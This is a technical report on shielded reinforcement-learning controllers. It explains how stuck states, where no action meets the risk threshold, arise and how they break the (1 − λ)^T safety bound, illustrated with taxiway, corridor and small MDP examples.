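# Stuck states in shielded controllers: when no action passes the safety check

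## What does a shield do, and how does it look ahead?

A shield is a runtime filter for an automated decision-maker, such as the program that steers a drone. At each step, it estimates the risk of the available actions and allows only those whose risk is below a fixed limit. Engineers mostly use shields with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by trying actions and collecting rewards. Such an agent has no guarantee of safety, because it must try unfamiliar actions to learn and may pick a dangerous one even after long training. A shield adds a guarantee from outside the agent, and engineers can rely on that guarantee without understanding how the agent works.

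The guarantee may not hold if a shielded system reaches a stuck state, in which nothing has gone wrong yet but no action passes the filter. How the system gets stuck and how this affects proofs of safety depend on how the shield calculates risk.

### Origins and present use

Roderick Bloem and co-workers proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to their inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents. Its shields enforce absolute safety, meaning that the bad event never happens as long as the environment stays within the modelled behaviour. One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds after every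 switch. The shield forbids opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres. A tank at 94 litres is still safe, but if the valve opens then, it may not close in time to prevent an overflow.

It is often impossible to eliminate all risk. A drone operator cannot rule out that another aircraft will behave erratically, and a shield that tolerates no risk might keep the drone on the ground. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced shields that calculate an action's chance of leading to failure and block the action only when that chance is too high. In tests on the smallest maze of the arcade game Pac-Man, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it.

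The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, *Communications of the ACM*, November 2025) describes a method that started in computer games and has only recently moved into robotics and autonomous driving. In the survey's own demonstration, a simulated drone delivers a package between buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind pushes it off course. With a risk limit of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way round the buildings. With a limit of 3% or 5%, it flew between them, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or with no shield.

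A shield usually has to stay on after training, because an agent that never suffers the consequences of a bad move has little reason to avoid it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents with and without a shield on a two-player version of Snake, then compared what they had learned. In most of the experiments, the agents trained with a shield behaved less safely.

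### Between agent and environment

A shield can filter actions before or after the agent chooses one. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen, passes it on if it is acceptable, and otherwise substitutes another one.

The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield is mostly a matter of engineering. Several common learning algorithms accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, which makes a pre-shield easy to attach. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. During training, however, replacing the agent's action can cause the reward to be credited to the wrong action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting it to the action that the system actually took.

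The difference hardly matters mathematically, because both kinds need the same information about which actions are acceptable in each state. Accordingly, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) defines a shield for an agent that sees its state correctly as a map from each state to a set of actions. The definition allows this set to be empty.

### The model and its safety values

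To fill in the map, a designer needs a model of how actions change the world. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

The unsafe set consists of the states in which the failure has already happened (here, the drone has hit the wall). The safety of a policy over some number of steps is the probability that the system avoids the unsafe set for that many steps.

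Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use a model small enough to calculate with by hand. An aircraft follows the centreline of a taxiway. It has five possible positions across the taxiway and three possible headings, which makes 15 states. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The controller can command straight, left or right, and the aircraft carries out the command with probability 0.9. Wind or a faulty actuator causes each of the other two moves with probability 0.05.

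How safe is a given state? The answer depends on what the controller does next, so shield designers usually take the best case. The best-case safety value V_n(s) is the highest probability, over all policies, of avoiding unsafe states for n steps from state s. It follows from a recursion that starts at the end and works backwards. With no steps left to go, only the present state counts:

V_0(s) = 1 if s is outside the unsafe set, and 0 if s is inside it.

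With k + 1 steps to go, the best policy takes the action whose successors have the highest average value over k steps:

V_{k+1}(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_k(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

Unsafe states keep the value 0 throughout because a failure cannot be undone. The computing time grows only linearly with the number of states, actions and steps, but realistic models have so many states that the computation is still difficult in practice.

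### The test an action has to pass

An absolute shield has two settings. One is the risk limit λ, the largest predicted failure probability that an action may have; the matching smallest safety probability is the required level q = 1 − λ. The other is the lookahead n. The shield allows action a in state s exactly when

Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_n(s′) ≥ q.

In words: take the action once, behave as safely as possible for n more steps, and see whether the chance of avoiding failure reaches q. "Absolute" here means that the same limit applies in every state, and it has nothing to do with the absolute safety of the water tank. (A relative shield instead compares each action with the safest one available in the same state.)

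Suppose the aircraft is one position left of the centreline and pointing left. If it turns right, it straightens out and keeps its position. If it goes straight, it drifts to the far-left position, still pointing left. If it turns left again, it has turned too far and fails. Scarbro and colleagues' published program splits each decision into five smaller steps, but the arithmetic is easier if a whole decision counts as one step.

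Take n = 1. From the straightened-out state no single move can cause a failure, so its V_1 is 1. From the far-left state only a right turn saves the aircraft, and a right turn succeeds with probability 0.9 at best, so its V_1 is 0.9. The commands then score as follows:

| Command | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 · 1 + 0.05 · 0.9 + 0.05 · 0 | 0.945 |
| Straight | 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.05 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 | 0.860 |
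| Left | 0.9 · 0 + 0.05 · 0.9 + 0.05 · 1 | 0.095 |

With q = 0.8, the shield allows the controller to turn right or go straight. With q = 0.9 it allows only the right turn.

### An optimistic test

The score of 0.860 for going straight is correct only if the controller makes the safest move afterwards, and nothing forces it to. At the next step the shield repeats the test, and the controller may again take the riskiest action that passes.

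*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a small process of three consecutive states. In each of the first two, the agent can choose between a harmless action and one that fails with probability 0.1. The last state has an unavoidable failure risk of 0.1. With λ = 0.2 and a lookahead that covers the whole process, the risky action in the first state has a predicted failure probability of 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, so it passes. This prediction assumes that the agent will choose the harmless action next. In the second state the risky action also has a predicted failure probability of 0.19, so it passes again. An agent that takes both risky actions has a total failure probability of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is over the limit even though each action was under it.

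The alternatives also have drawbacks. A shield could track the risk the agent has already taken and become stricter as it accumulates, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes such schemes as conservative and hard to compute. They also restrict the agent because of past risks that turned out well. The shield could instead base its prediction on the worst possible later actions, but Jansen and colleagues warned that this may restrict the agent too much or leave it with no action at all.

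So the optimistic test remains common. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both start from a fixed threshold on best-case safety and ignore past risk, the first explicitly to keep the computation tractable. If an action passes, safety at level q is still possible after it, but whether the system stays safe depends on how long it runs.

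### Lookahead and operating time

The shield's lookahead n is easy to confuse with the mission's operating time T. The lookahead is the number of future steps covered by the shield's prediction for one action, while the operating time is the number of steps over which somebody wants to bound the safety of the whole system. In the taxiway experiments, Scarbro and colleagues kept the lookahead at 5 and varied the operating time from 1 to 30. They also proved a lower bound on safety over T steps, under assumptions that include the absence of stuck states. The bound depends on λ and T but not on n, which they call somewhat counterintuitive.

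The length of the lookahead affects which actions pass. In the taxiway example, the score for going straight falls from 0.860 at n = 1 to 0.819 at n = 2 and 0.780 at n = 3, so a shield with q = 0.8 starts to block it at n = 3. The far-left position leaves little margin for error, and a longer lookahead includes more of the mishaps that can follow from it. In general, avoiding failure for longer is never easier, so V_n(s) never rises as n grows, and with q fixed, a longer lookahead never adds an action to the allowed set.

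Looking ahead forever rarely works when risks are probabilistic. If every step carries a small unavoidable chance of failure, failure is certain in the long run, so every V_n(s) tends to zero as n grows and the shield eventually forbids every action. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in a learned model accumulate as the prediction gets longer. They looked ahead 10 steps for Pac-Man, and the drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* used 20.

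A short lookahead, by contrast, ignores dangers beyond its range. In the Pac-Man mazes with three or four ghosts, a ten-step lookahead was too short to keep the agent from being encircled, and in the largest maze the agent won no games with or without the shield. In their work on Snake, Könighofer and colleagues list this as a limit of their method, since an agent can make a series of acceptable moves and still end up where every available action carries a high risk. They advise a lookahead longer than the distance between one decision point and the next, but concede that each extra step takes more computing time.

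## What is a stuck state, and how does a system get into one?

The taxiway aircraft can get stuck. Suppose it is at the far left of the taxiway, pointing left, and the shield requires q = 0.9 and checks one decision ahead (n = 1). Only a right turn can keep it on the taxiway. A right-turn command succeeds with probability 0.9 and leaves the aircraft at the far left, pointing straight ahead. V_1 is 0.95 there, because a stray left turn (probability 0.05) would take it over the edge. The right-turn command scores 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.855, and the other two commands score about 0.05 each. No command reaches 0.9, so the shield allows none, although the aircraft is still on the taxiway.

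### The definition

For a given risk limit and lookahead, Scarbro and colleagues divide the states of a model into three sets:

- states in which the shield allows at least one action
- unsafe states
- all the remaining states, which they call stuck.

The value recursion gives a shorter test. V_{n+1}(s) is the score of the best action in s, because the recursion takes the maximum of the same sums that the shield compares with q. A state outside the unsafe set is therefore stuck exactly when

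V_{n+1}(s) < q.

Whether a state is stuck depends on the shield's settings as well as on the world. At q = 0.8 the aircraft at the far left is not stuck, because a score of 0.855 passes. It is also not stuck at q = 0.9 if n = 0, because the shield then scores only the current move and the right turn scores exactly 0.9. The taxiway shield in Scarbro and colleagues' experiments left at least one allowed action in every state. It also scored only the current move, because its lookahead of 5 covers only the five small steps of a single decision. With q = 0.9 and n = 1, the far-left state and its mirror image at the far right are stuck, and the other 13 states are not.

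A state is stuck when even the best action falls short of the required safety level. It may fall short by only a thousandth, or a crash may already be certain. At the far left, for example, if the controller turns right and then avoids every risk it can, the aircraft gets through this decision and the next with probability 0.855.

Computer scientists also call this situation a deadlock. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, 2020) warn that a shield with a fixed threshold can cause deadlocks, and instead use a relative shield, which always allows the safest action. Uncertain perception can also leave an agent with no allowed action, even if every individual state has one.

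### What the controller does when nothing is allowed

Scarbro and colleagues treat stuck states in two ways. Under the halting reading, which they use in the main text of their paper, the agent takes no further action once the shield allows no actions. Their shielded model contains transitions only for allowed actions, so no transition leads out of a stuck state. In their experiments, a run also ends when the aircraft gets stuck, and they report the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing the run separately. Scarbro and Mangal later kept these three outcomes.

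The proof of their safety bound needs something else. It tracks the probability of being in each state from one step to the next, using a matrix that requires an action for every state. The controller must therefore be a total function, which assigns an action to every state, including the stuck ones. Since the shield offers no choice in a stuck state, Scarbro and colleagues let the controller take any action there. Formally, they replace the shield's action set with

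- the allowed actions, if there are any
- the full set of actions A, if there are none.

This is the any-action reading. When the aircraft is at the far left, the halting reading means that the run ends with the aircraft on the taxiway and does not count as a failure. Under the any-action reading, the controller may turn left, which causes an immediate failure with probability 0.95.

The any-action reading is the one that matters for worst-case claims. Such a claim says that every controller that obeys the shield, meaning that it chooses an allowed action whenever there is one, stays safe with at least a certain probability. In a stuck state no action is allowed, so a controller can do anything and still obey the shield. The bound must therefore hold even for a controller that turns left at the far left. The halting reading avoids this problem only by adding a rule about stuck states that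 the shield itself does not contain. Scarbro and colleagues instead assume in their proof that no obedient controller ever reaches a stuck state.

The halting rule may also require something the machine cannot do. In the taxiway model, the aircraft moves forward at every step, whatever the command. If it could brake, braking would be a fourth command, and the shield would score it like the others. Assuming that a stationary aircraft cannot fail, braking would score 1 and pass, so the state would not be stuck. So if a model includes everything the controller can do, the controller has no safe way to halt in a stuck state. The halting rule makes more sense when the system has a way out that the model omits. Scarbro and colleagues consider the rule reasonable for a system that can abort its operation or return control to a person.

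### How an allowed action can lead to a stuck state

If a system starts in a state with an allowed action, it can get stuck only by taking an allowed action that leads to a stuck state. The shield scored that action by averaging V_n over the possible next states. But whether a particular next state s′ is stuck depends on V_{n+1}(s′), which looks one step further and concerns s′ alone. This leaves two possibilities for a stuck s′:

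- V_n(s′) is at least q, and the extra step brings the value below q. The lookahead was too short.
- V_n(s′) is already below q, but other next states raised the average to q or more.

Every stuck state that a shielded system can reach falls under one or the other.

### Short lookahead

A one-way corridor shows the effect of a short lookahead without any chance events. An agent stands at the entrance and can go in or turn away. The corridor has five cells, numbered 5 to 1 from the entrance, and ends at 0, where the agent crashes. Once inside, the agent moves one cell per step and can't stop or turn back. Let λ = 0, so that q = 1, and let n = 3.

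1. At the entrance, going in leads to cell 5. The crash is five steps away from there, so V_3(5) = 1 and the shield allows the agent to enter.
2. In cell 5, the only action leads to cell 4. The crash is four steps away from there, so V_3(4) = 1 and the action passes.
3. In cell 4, the only action leads to cell 3. The crash is three steps away from there, so V_3(3) = 0 and the shield blocks the action.

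The agent is stuck in cell 4. The crash has been inevitable since the agent entered the corridor, yet every action it took had a predicted risk of zero.

With a lookahead of n = 4, the agent still enters the corridor and is stuck as soon as it reaches cell 5. With n = 5, the shield blocks the entrance because V_5(5) = 0, and the agent is not stuck because it can still turn away. The shield needs a lookahead of at least L to keep the agent out of a corridor of L cells, so any finite lookahead fails if the corridor is long enough.

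A longer lookahead can add stuck states but never remove them, because V_n never rises as n grows. With n = 3, cells 1 to 4 are stuck, and with n = 5 all five are. A longer lookahead helps when it also keeps the system from entering them.

It can do harm on the taxiway. At q = 0.9, no state is stuck with n = 0, but with n = 1 the aircraft can get stuck even if its controller always gives the safest command. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline and the controller commands it to go straight, but the wind turns it left. The shield now allows only a right turn. If the aircraft goes straight instead of turning right, it ends up at the far left, pointing left, and is stuck. Each mishap has probability 0.05, and the same can happen on the right, so the aircraft gets stuck within two decisions in one run out of 200.

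*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the corridor problem with a robot near two vats of acid. The robot looks two squares ahead, which is enough to avoid the nearer vat. But a conveyor belt leads to the other vat, and the robot cannot tell that stepping onto the belt makes falling in unavoidable.

Their survey of earlier methods shows how hard it is to look further ahead. In the worst case, one shield for Atari games had to check every possible path over five steps, which already took a lot of computation. Another reached 15 steps by simulating the future in a learned model of the game. To limit the build-up of model errors, Goodall and Belardinelli stop the simulation early and add a learned estimate of the risk beyond that point. This extends the lookahead but gives up the strict guarantee, because the estimate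 may be wrong.

An exact calculation during operation also becomes slow as the shield looks further ahead. The 2020 shield by Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues for two-player Snake builds a model of the near future before each decision, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of steps. Up to 17 steps, every calculation finished within a second. At 20 steps the slowest took about three seconds, and close to 30 steps the average was more than ten seconds. Könighofer and colleagues consider that acceptable in a factory, where a robot's task may last minutes, but it is far too slow for the game.

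### Averaging over the next states

A longer lookahead does not help with the other cause. Let λ = 0.1, so q = 0.9, and suppose an agent is in state B, which has an action called "go". With probability 1/11, "go" leads to a haven, where the agent is safe forever. With probability 10/11, it leads to a state X, which has two actions. The better one reaches the haven with probability 0.89 and otherwise crashes. The other always crashes.

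For any lookahead of at least 1, V_n(X) is 0.89, and "go" scores

1/11 · 1 + 10/11 · 0.89 = 9.9/11 = 0.9.

That is exactly the required level, so the shield allows "go". In X, the better action scores 0.89, so the shield blocks both actions. After one allowed action, the agent is stuck with probability 10/11. All the danger in X comes from the next move, so unlimited lookahead gives the same scores.

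The score of 0.9 for "go" is correct if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. But that requires taking the better action in X, which the shield blocks. The test in B therefore relies on a later action that fails the same test in X. The corridor has the same flaw, because V_3(4) = 1 relies on the agent moving on from cell 4, which the shield then blocks.

The agent can get from B into a stuck X only when λ is at least 0.10 and below 0.11, because "go" passes when q is at most 0.90 and X is stuck when q is above 0.89. If the designer raises λ to 0.11, the better action in X passes. If the designer lowers it to 0.09, the shield blocks "go", and B is stuck unless it has another action that passes. Other transition probabilities produce the same trap at any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, so no single setting is safe for all systems.

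The example is similar to, but simpler than, a construction that Scarbro and colleagues call entrapment. In their construction, either lengthening the lookahead or changing the risk limit is enough to make the stuck state unreachable.

This pattern can arise without contrived probabilities. On the taxiway with q = 0.9 and n = 2, suppose the aircraft is again one position left of the centreline and pointing left. A right turn scores 0.936, mostly because it succeeds nine times out of ten and leaves the aircraft in a state where V_2 is above 0.99. One time in twenty, the aircraft goes straight instead and ends up at the far left, where V_2 is only 0.855, but the more likely good outcome keeps the average high. If the aircraft does end up at the far left, its best command scores 0.812 and it is stuck.

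### The one combination without reachable stuck states

The two causes depend on different settings. The table gives the answer for each combination, assuming the agent starts in a state with an allowed action and sees its state correctly.

| Risk limit | Finite lookahead | Unlimited lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | Can get stuck (the corridor with n = 3) | Cannot get stuck |
| 0 < λ < 1 | Can get stuck (the corridor, or B and X) | Can get stuck (B and X) |

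The one negative answer has a short proof. Take a model with finitely many states and actions, and let V(s) be the limit of V_n(s) as n grows. The limit exists because V_n(s) never rises and never falls below 0. It is the highest probability of avoiding failure forever. Outside the unsafe set it satisfies the same recursion as before, now with V on both sides:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′).

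Now suppose the shield allows action a in state s.

1. Since λ = 0, the required level is 1, so the average of V over the next states is 1.
2. No value of V exceeds 1. An average of such values can equal 1 only if V(s′) = 1 for every next state s′ that has a positive probability.
3. Each such s′ is outside the unsafe set, because unsafe states have the value 0. By the recursion, the best action in s′ scores V(s′) = 1, so the shield allows it.

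Every possible next state therefore also has an allowed action. The same argument applies after each step, so the agent never reaches a stuck state and never fails.

Each setting removes one of the causes. With q = 1, good outcomes cannot make up for a bad one, because a single next state with a value below 1 brings the average below 1. With an unlimited lookahead, a state's value does not drop when the agent arrives there, because the lookahead already included every later step.

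At zero risk, a long enough finite lookahead has the same effect as an unlimited one. As n grows, the set of states with V_n(s) = 1 can only shrink. Each set determines the next, so if the set stays the same for one step, it never changes again. Until then it loses at least one state per step, so a lookahead equal to the number of states is always sufficient. In the corridor, a lookahead of 5 was enough. These sets depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

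The original shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, including the one for the water tank, allow no risk. Heck and colleagues restate the formal result behind such shields, which is that when no risk is allowed, a single shield can make every controller safe while leaving every already safe controller unchanged. They prove that no such shield exists in general for a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1.

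Their counterexample for a limit of 0.5 has five states. The process moves to one of two states with equal probability, and in each the agent can choose a harmless action or certain failure. An agent that would choose failure in only one of them has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but an agent that would choose it in both has a risk of 1. When the agent chooses failure in one state, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with an acceptable agent, while allowing it in both states lets the unacceptable one through.

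The guarantee at zero risk does not help the taxiway aircraft, because two stray turns in the same direction cause a failure from any position. With λ = 0 and a lookahead of even one decision, all 15 states are therefore stuck, including the starting state on the centreline.

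## Why does a reachable stuck state break the lower bound on safety?

A shield tests one action at a time, but an operator wants to know how likely the whole run is to end without a failure. The total risk can exceed the risk limit λ even when each action passes the test, as it did with two actions in the process with three consecutive states.

When λ is above zero, each step can allow some risk, and the risk builds up. Scarbro and colleagues proved a limit on the total, but their proof works only if the system cannot get stuck.

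### The theorem

Take an absolute shield with risk limit λ and any lookahead n. Theorem 1 in their paper has two premises:

- **Initially safe:** the initial state has at least one allowed action.
- **No stuck:** no controller that obeys the shield can reach a stuck state from the initial state.

Under these premises, every controller that obeys the shield avoids the unsafe states for T steps with probability at least

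q^T = (1 − λ)^T.

The name "initially safe" is slightly misleading, because the condition requires more than that nothing has gone wrong at the start. A system can start in a stuck state before anything has gone wrong.

The bound falls quickly as the operating time grows:

| Required level | T = 10 | T = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.042 |
| q = 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.740 |

With q = 0.9, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 30 steps is only about 4%. Raising it to 95% requires q to be about 0.9983, which means a risk limit of about 0.17% per action. But a state is stuck when its best action scores below q, so raising q can create more stuck states and make the no-stuck premise harder to meet.

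The theorem covers only systems with correct state information, so it does not apply to the taxiway experiments in the same paper, where a neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. It also does not apply to relative shields, because in some states even the safest action is almost certain to fail.

### The proof

The proof first changes the model so that the system stays in any unsafe state it enters. This doesn't change the probability of failure, but it means that a run has failed by time t exactly when it is in an unsafe state at time t. It is therefore enough to track the probability of being in each state from step to step, without tracking the paths that lead there.

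Let d_t(s) be the probability that the system is in state s after t steps. The proof compares two quantities. One is the probability that the system is in a state where the shield allows something:

m_t = Σ d_t(s), summed over the states with an allowed action.

The other is the expected best-case safety value:

W_t = Σ d_t(s) · V_n(s), summed over all states.

**One shielded step.** Suppose that at time t the system is in a state with an allowed action. An obedient controller takes an allowed action, and the shield's test ensures that the average of V_n over the next states is at least q. The system is in such a state with probability m_t. The remaining states add nothing negative, because V_n is never below 0. Hence

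W_{t+1} ≥ q · m_t.

This inequality needs no assumption about stuck states. It holds whatever the controller does in them.

**Repeating the step.** To use the same argument at time t + 1, the proof needs a lower bound on m_{t+1}, and so far it has one only for W_{t+1}. These are different things. A high W_{t+1} means that a sufficiently careful policy could probably keep the system safe for n more steps. A high m_{t+1} means that the shield will probably allow an action. The proof can pass from one to the other if

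m_{t+1} ≥ W_{t+1}.

This is certainly true if, in every state the system can be in, V_n is no larger than an indicator that equals 1 where the shield allows an action and 0 elsewhere. There are three cases:

| Kind of state | V_n | Indicator | Is V_n ≤ indicator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an allowed action | At most 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Stuck | Can be positive | 0 | Not in general |

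The no-stuck premise removes the last row, and combining the two inequalities gives m_{t+1} ≥ q · m_t. The initially-safe premise gives m_0 = 1, so m_T ≥ q^T after T steps. A state with an allowed action is never unsafe, so the system avoids failure with probability at least q^T. This bound holds even if the controller follows a different rule at each step, because the argument requires only that each action passed the test.

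The last row of the table shows how a reachable stuck state breaks the lower bound. When the shield evaluates an action that could lead to a stuck state, it counts the chance that the system could survive from that state, but the controller may take any action once it arrives. A stuck state with V_n = 0 would not break the bound, because the shield has already counted it as a failure.

### Why the lookahead is missing from the bound

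The proof uses V_n throughout, but a shorter argument shows why n does not appear in the result. V_n is 0 in unsafe states and at most 1 everywhere else, so an action's score is at most the probability that the system survives the next step. If an action scores at least q, the system therefore survives that step with probability at least q. If every step begins in a state with an allowed action, the system survives T steps with probability at least q^T.

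This argument uses the prediction only for the next step. A worst-case bound cannot use the rest, which assumes that the controller will act as safely as possible, because an obedient controller does not have to do so.

The lookahead still matters for a particular system because it affects whether the theorem applies. Scarbro and colleagues also note that a longer lookahead may make a given system safer in ways their theorem does not cover.

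### The bound cannot be raised

No proof can give a better formula that depends only on λ and T. Scarbro and colleagues show this with a model that has two states, working and unsafe. In the working state, V_n is 1 for every n, so some action there must be harmless. Another action keeps the system working with probability q and causes a failure with probability λ.

The risky action scores q · 1 + λ · 0 = q, so it barely passes the safety check with any lookahead. An obedient controller can take it at every step, and the system then survives T steps with probability exactly q^T. No state is stuck, so both premises hold.

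The example depends on the harmless action. Without it, the best-case value over n steps would be q^n, and the risky action would score only q^(n+1). Since q^(n+1) is below q for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1 and any lookahead of at least one step, the working state would be stuck.

Most systems do better than the formula because not every state allows a maximally risky action. The taxiway aircraft is an example. With q = 0.9 and n = 0, none of its 15 states is stuck, so the theorem applies. Over three decisions, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.9³ = 0.729. The actual worst case is 0.865, found by working backwards through the model and choosing the most dangerous allowed command each time. The aircraft starts on the centreline pointing straight ahead, where no single move can cause a failure, and steering it into the most exposed position takes two decisions.

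### What happens when the premise fails

In the earlier example with states B and X, q = 0.9. The shield allows "go" in B, which leads to X with probability 10/11 and otherwise to the haven. It allows no action in X, where the better action succeeds with probability 0.89.

In the proof, m_0 = 1 at the start, and the expected best-case value W_1 is 0.9, the score of "go". This equals q · m_0, so the first inequality holds. But the shield allows an action only in the haven, so m_1 is 1/11, or about 0.09. The rest of W_1, about 0.81, comes from X. The proof requires m_1 to be at least 0.9, about ten times its actual value.

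In X, every action counts as following the shield, including the one that always crashes. For T = 2, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.9² = 0.81, but the worst controller that follows the shield stays safe with probability 1/11.

The worst obedient controller's chance of survival can be made arbitrarily small. Suppose the better action in X succeeds with probability 0.899 and "go" reaches the haven with probability 1/101. "Go" still scores exactly 0.9 and X is still stuck, but the worst obedient controller now survives two steps less than 1% of the time. Scarbro and colleagues therefore note that any lower bound above zero needs additional assumptions.

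The bound can also fail without any chance events. In the corridor with λ = 0 and n = 3, the formula gives a lower bound of 1 on the probability of staying safe, for every operating time. But the agent takes two allowed steps and is then stuck in cell 4. If it carries on, it is certain to crash on the sixth step.

These examples were built to go wrong, but the taxiway was not. Set q = 0.9 and n = 1, which makes the far-left position pointing left, and its mirror image, stuck. An obedient controller can now do the following:

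1. On the centreline, pointing straight ahead, it commands a left turn. The command scores 0.9525 and passes.
2. One position to the left, pointing left, it commands a right turn, which straightens the aircraft out. This scores 0.945 and passes.
3. Still one position to the left, it commands another left turn. This scores 0.9075 and passes.
4. The aircraft is now probably at the far left, pointing left, and is stuck. The controller commands a left turn, which causes a failure with probability 0.95.

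The aircraft gets stuck if it carries out the first three commands as given, which happens with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Allowing for stray moves, the worst obedient controller gets the aircraft through four decisions with probability 0.169, whereas the formula gives 0.656.

The comparison with other settings shows how much depends on the stuck states. In each row, the controller chooses the most dangerous allowed command until it gets stuck, and does so again if the aircraft later leaves the stuck state:

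| Lookahead | Command in a stuck state at the far left | Worst-case safety over four decisions |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | No state is stuck | 0.817 |
| n = 1 | Left, the most dangerous | 0.169 |
| n = 1 | Right, the safest | 0.864 |

A longer lookahead blocks some dangerous commands, so it slightly raises the lower bound on safety if the aircraft behaves sensibly when stuck. If the aircraft may do anything when stuck, the same lookahead reduces the bound from 0.817 to 0.169.

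### What survives

A weaker bound can still hold when a stuck state is reachable. If the system rarely gets stuck, or usually stays safe when it does, most of the guarantee should remain. The inequality below makes this precise. It is this report's extension of the proof and does not appear in Scarbro and colleagues' paper.

Keep the initially-safe premise, drop the no-stuck premise, and define two numbers:

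- **p** is an upper bound on the probability that an obedient controller gets stuck within the first T − 1 steps. Getting stuck at the very end does not matter, because the system needs no further action.
- **h** is the lowest probability, over all stuck states and all times of getting stuck, that the system avoids failure for the rest of the T steps. It depends on the fallback, and on the controller too if the fallback later hands control back.

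Then the system avoids failure for T steps with probability at least

q^T − (1 − h) · p.

The proof compares the real system with an imaginary one that halts safely as soon as it gets stuck.

1. In the imaginary system, a run that has not failed is either in a state with an allowed action or halted. In the first case it survives the next step with probability at least q. In the second it survives with certainty. Each step therefore keeps at least a fraction q of the surviving probability, and the imaginary system avoids failure for T steps with probability at least q^T.
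2. The two systems behave identically until they get stuck, so a run that never gets stuck has the same outcome in both.
3. Every run that gets stuck counts as safe in the imaginary system. In the real one, such runs stay safe with probability at least h. The real system therefore loses at most a fraction 1 − h of the stuck runs, whose total probability is at most p.

Subtracting this loss from q^T gives the inequality.

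In the example with B and X, T = 2 and p = 10/11. The table compares the inequality with the exact probability of avoiding failure:

| What the system does in X | h | Lower bound | Exact safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action that always crashes | 0 | −0.10 (vacuous) | 0.09 |
| Takes the better action | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Halts safely | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |

With h = 1, the halting reading, the original formula holds even without the premise that the controller never gets stuck. With h = 0, the bound is q^T − p, which is useful only if p, the probability of getting stuck, is less than q^T. For example, with q = 0.99 and T = 30, p = 0.05 lowers the guarantee from 0.74 to 0.69 at worst. The value of p depends on the system, and in some models it comes arbitrarily close to 1.

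### A tighter version

The inequality counts some of the risk twice. The term q^T already allows for a failure probability of λ at each step, even after the system gets stuck, and (1 − h) · p then counts the fallback's entire risk as well.

To avoid this, imagine that a stuck system carries on and fails with probability λ at each remaining step. Every step still succeeds with probability at least q, so this imaginary system also has a total safety of at least q^T. A run that gets stuck with r steps left survives them with probability q^r, which is at most q because r is at least 1. The real system keeps at least a fraction h of those runs, so it loses at most q − h of them. This gives a better lower bound:

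- q^T − (q − h) · p, if h is below q
- q^T, if h is at least q.

For the better action in X, the bound rises from 0.71 to 0.80. For the action that always crashes it remains below zero.

The formula therefore still holds when the system can get stuck, if the fallback keeps the system safe for the rest of the run with probability at least q. It is also enough to meet a weaker condition, that whenever the system is stuck, the fallback keeps it safe through the next step with probability at least q. The safest command on the taxiway meets this condition at q = 0.9, because it keeps the aircraft safe through the next decision with probability exactly 0.9. This is why the last row of the taxiway table lies above 0.656 even though the aircraft can get stuck.

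### What a guarantee counts as safe

The choice of h also affects how to interpret a comparison between a guarantee and an experiment. Scarbro and Mangal prove a bound of the same product form for systems with uncertain perception. Each factor combines the probability that the chosen action is acceptable in the true state with the probability that an acceptable action keeps the system in a designated safe set. Their proof multiplies these factors over the steps and assumes every action comes from the shield, so it has no factor for a step where the shield allows no action.

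In the tests, acceptable actions carried no risk of leaving the safe set in the model, so only the probability that an action was acceptable mattered. One test, a grid world called Obstacle, has an agent that must avoid certain cells but gets only three different sensor readings for 50 states. With a per-step level of 0.95, the lower bound on safety over 25 steps is 0.95²⁵ = 0.277. In 200 simulated runs with randomly drawn sensor error rates, 5.5% failed, 80.5% got stuck and 14% finished.

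Scarbro and Mangal count stuck runs as not failed, which corresponds to h = 1. They do this because a stuck system has not necessarily left the safe set, and their simulations end a run when it gets stuck. Counting them this way puts the measured safety at 94.5%, far above the guarantee. If every stuck run had gone on to fail, it would have been 14%, about half the guaranteed figure.

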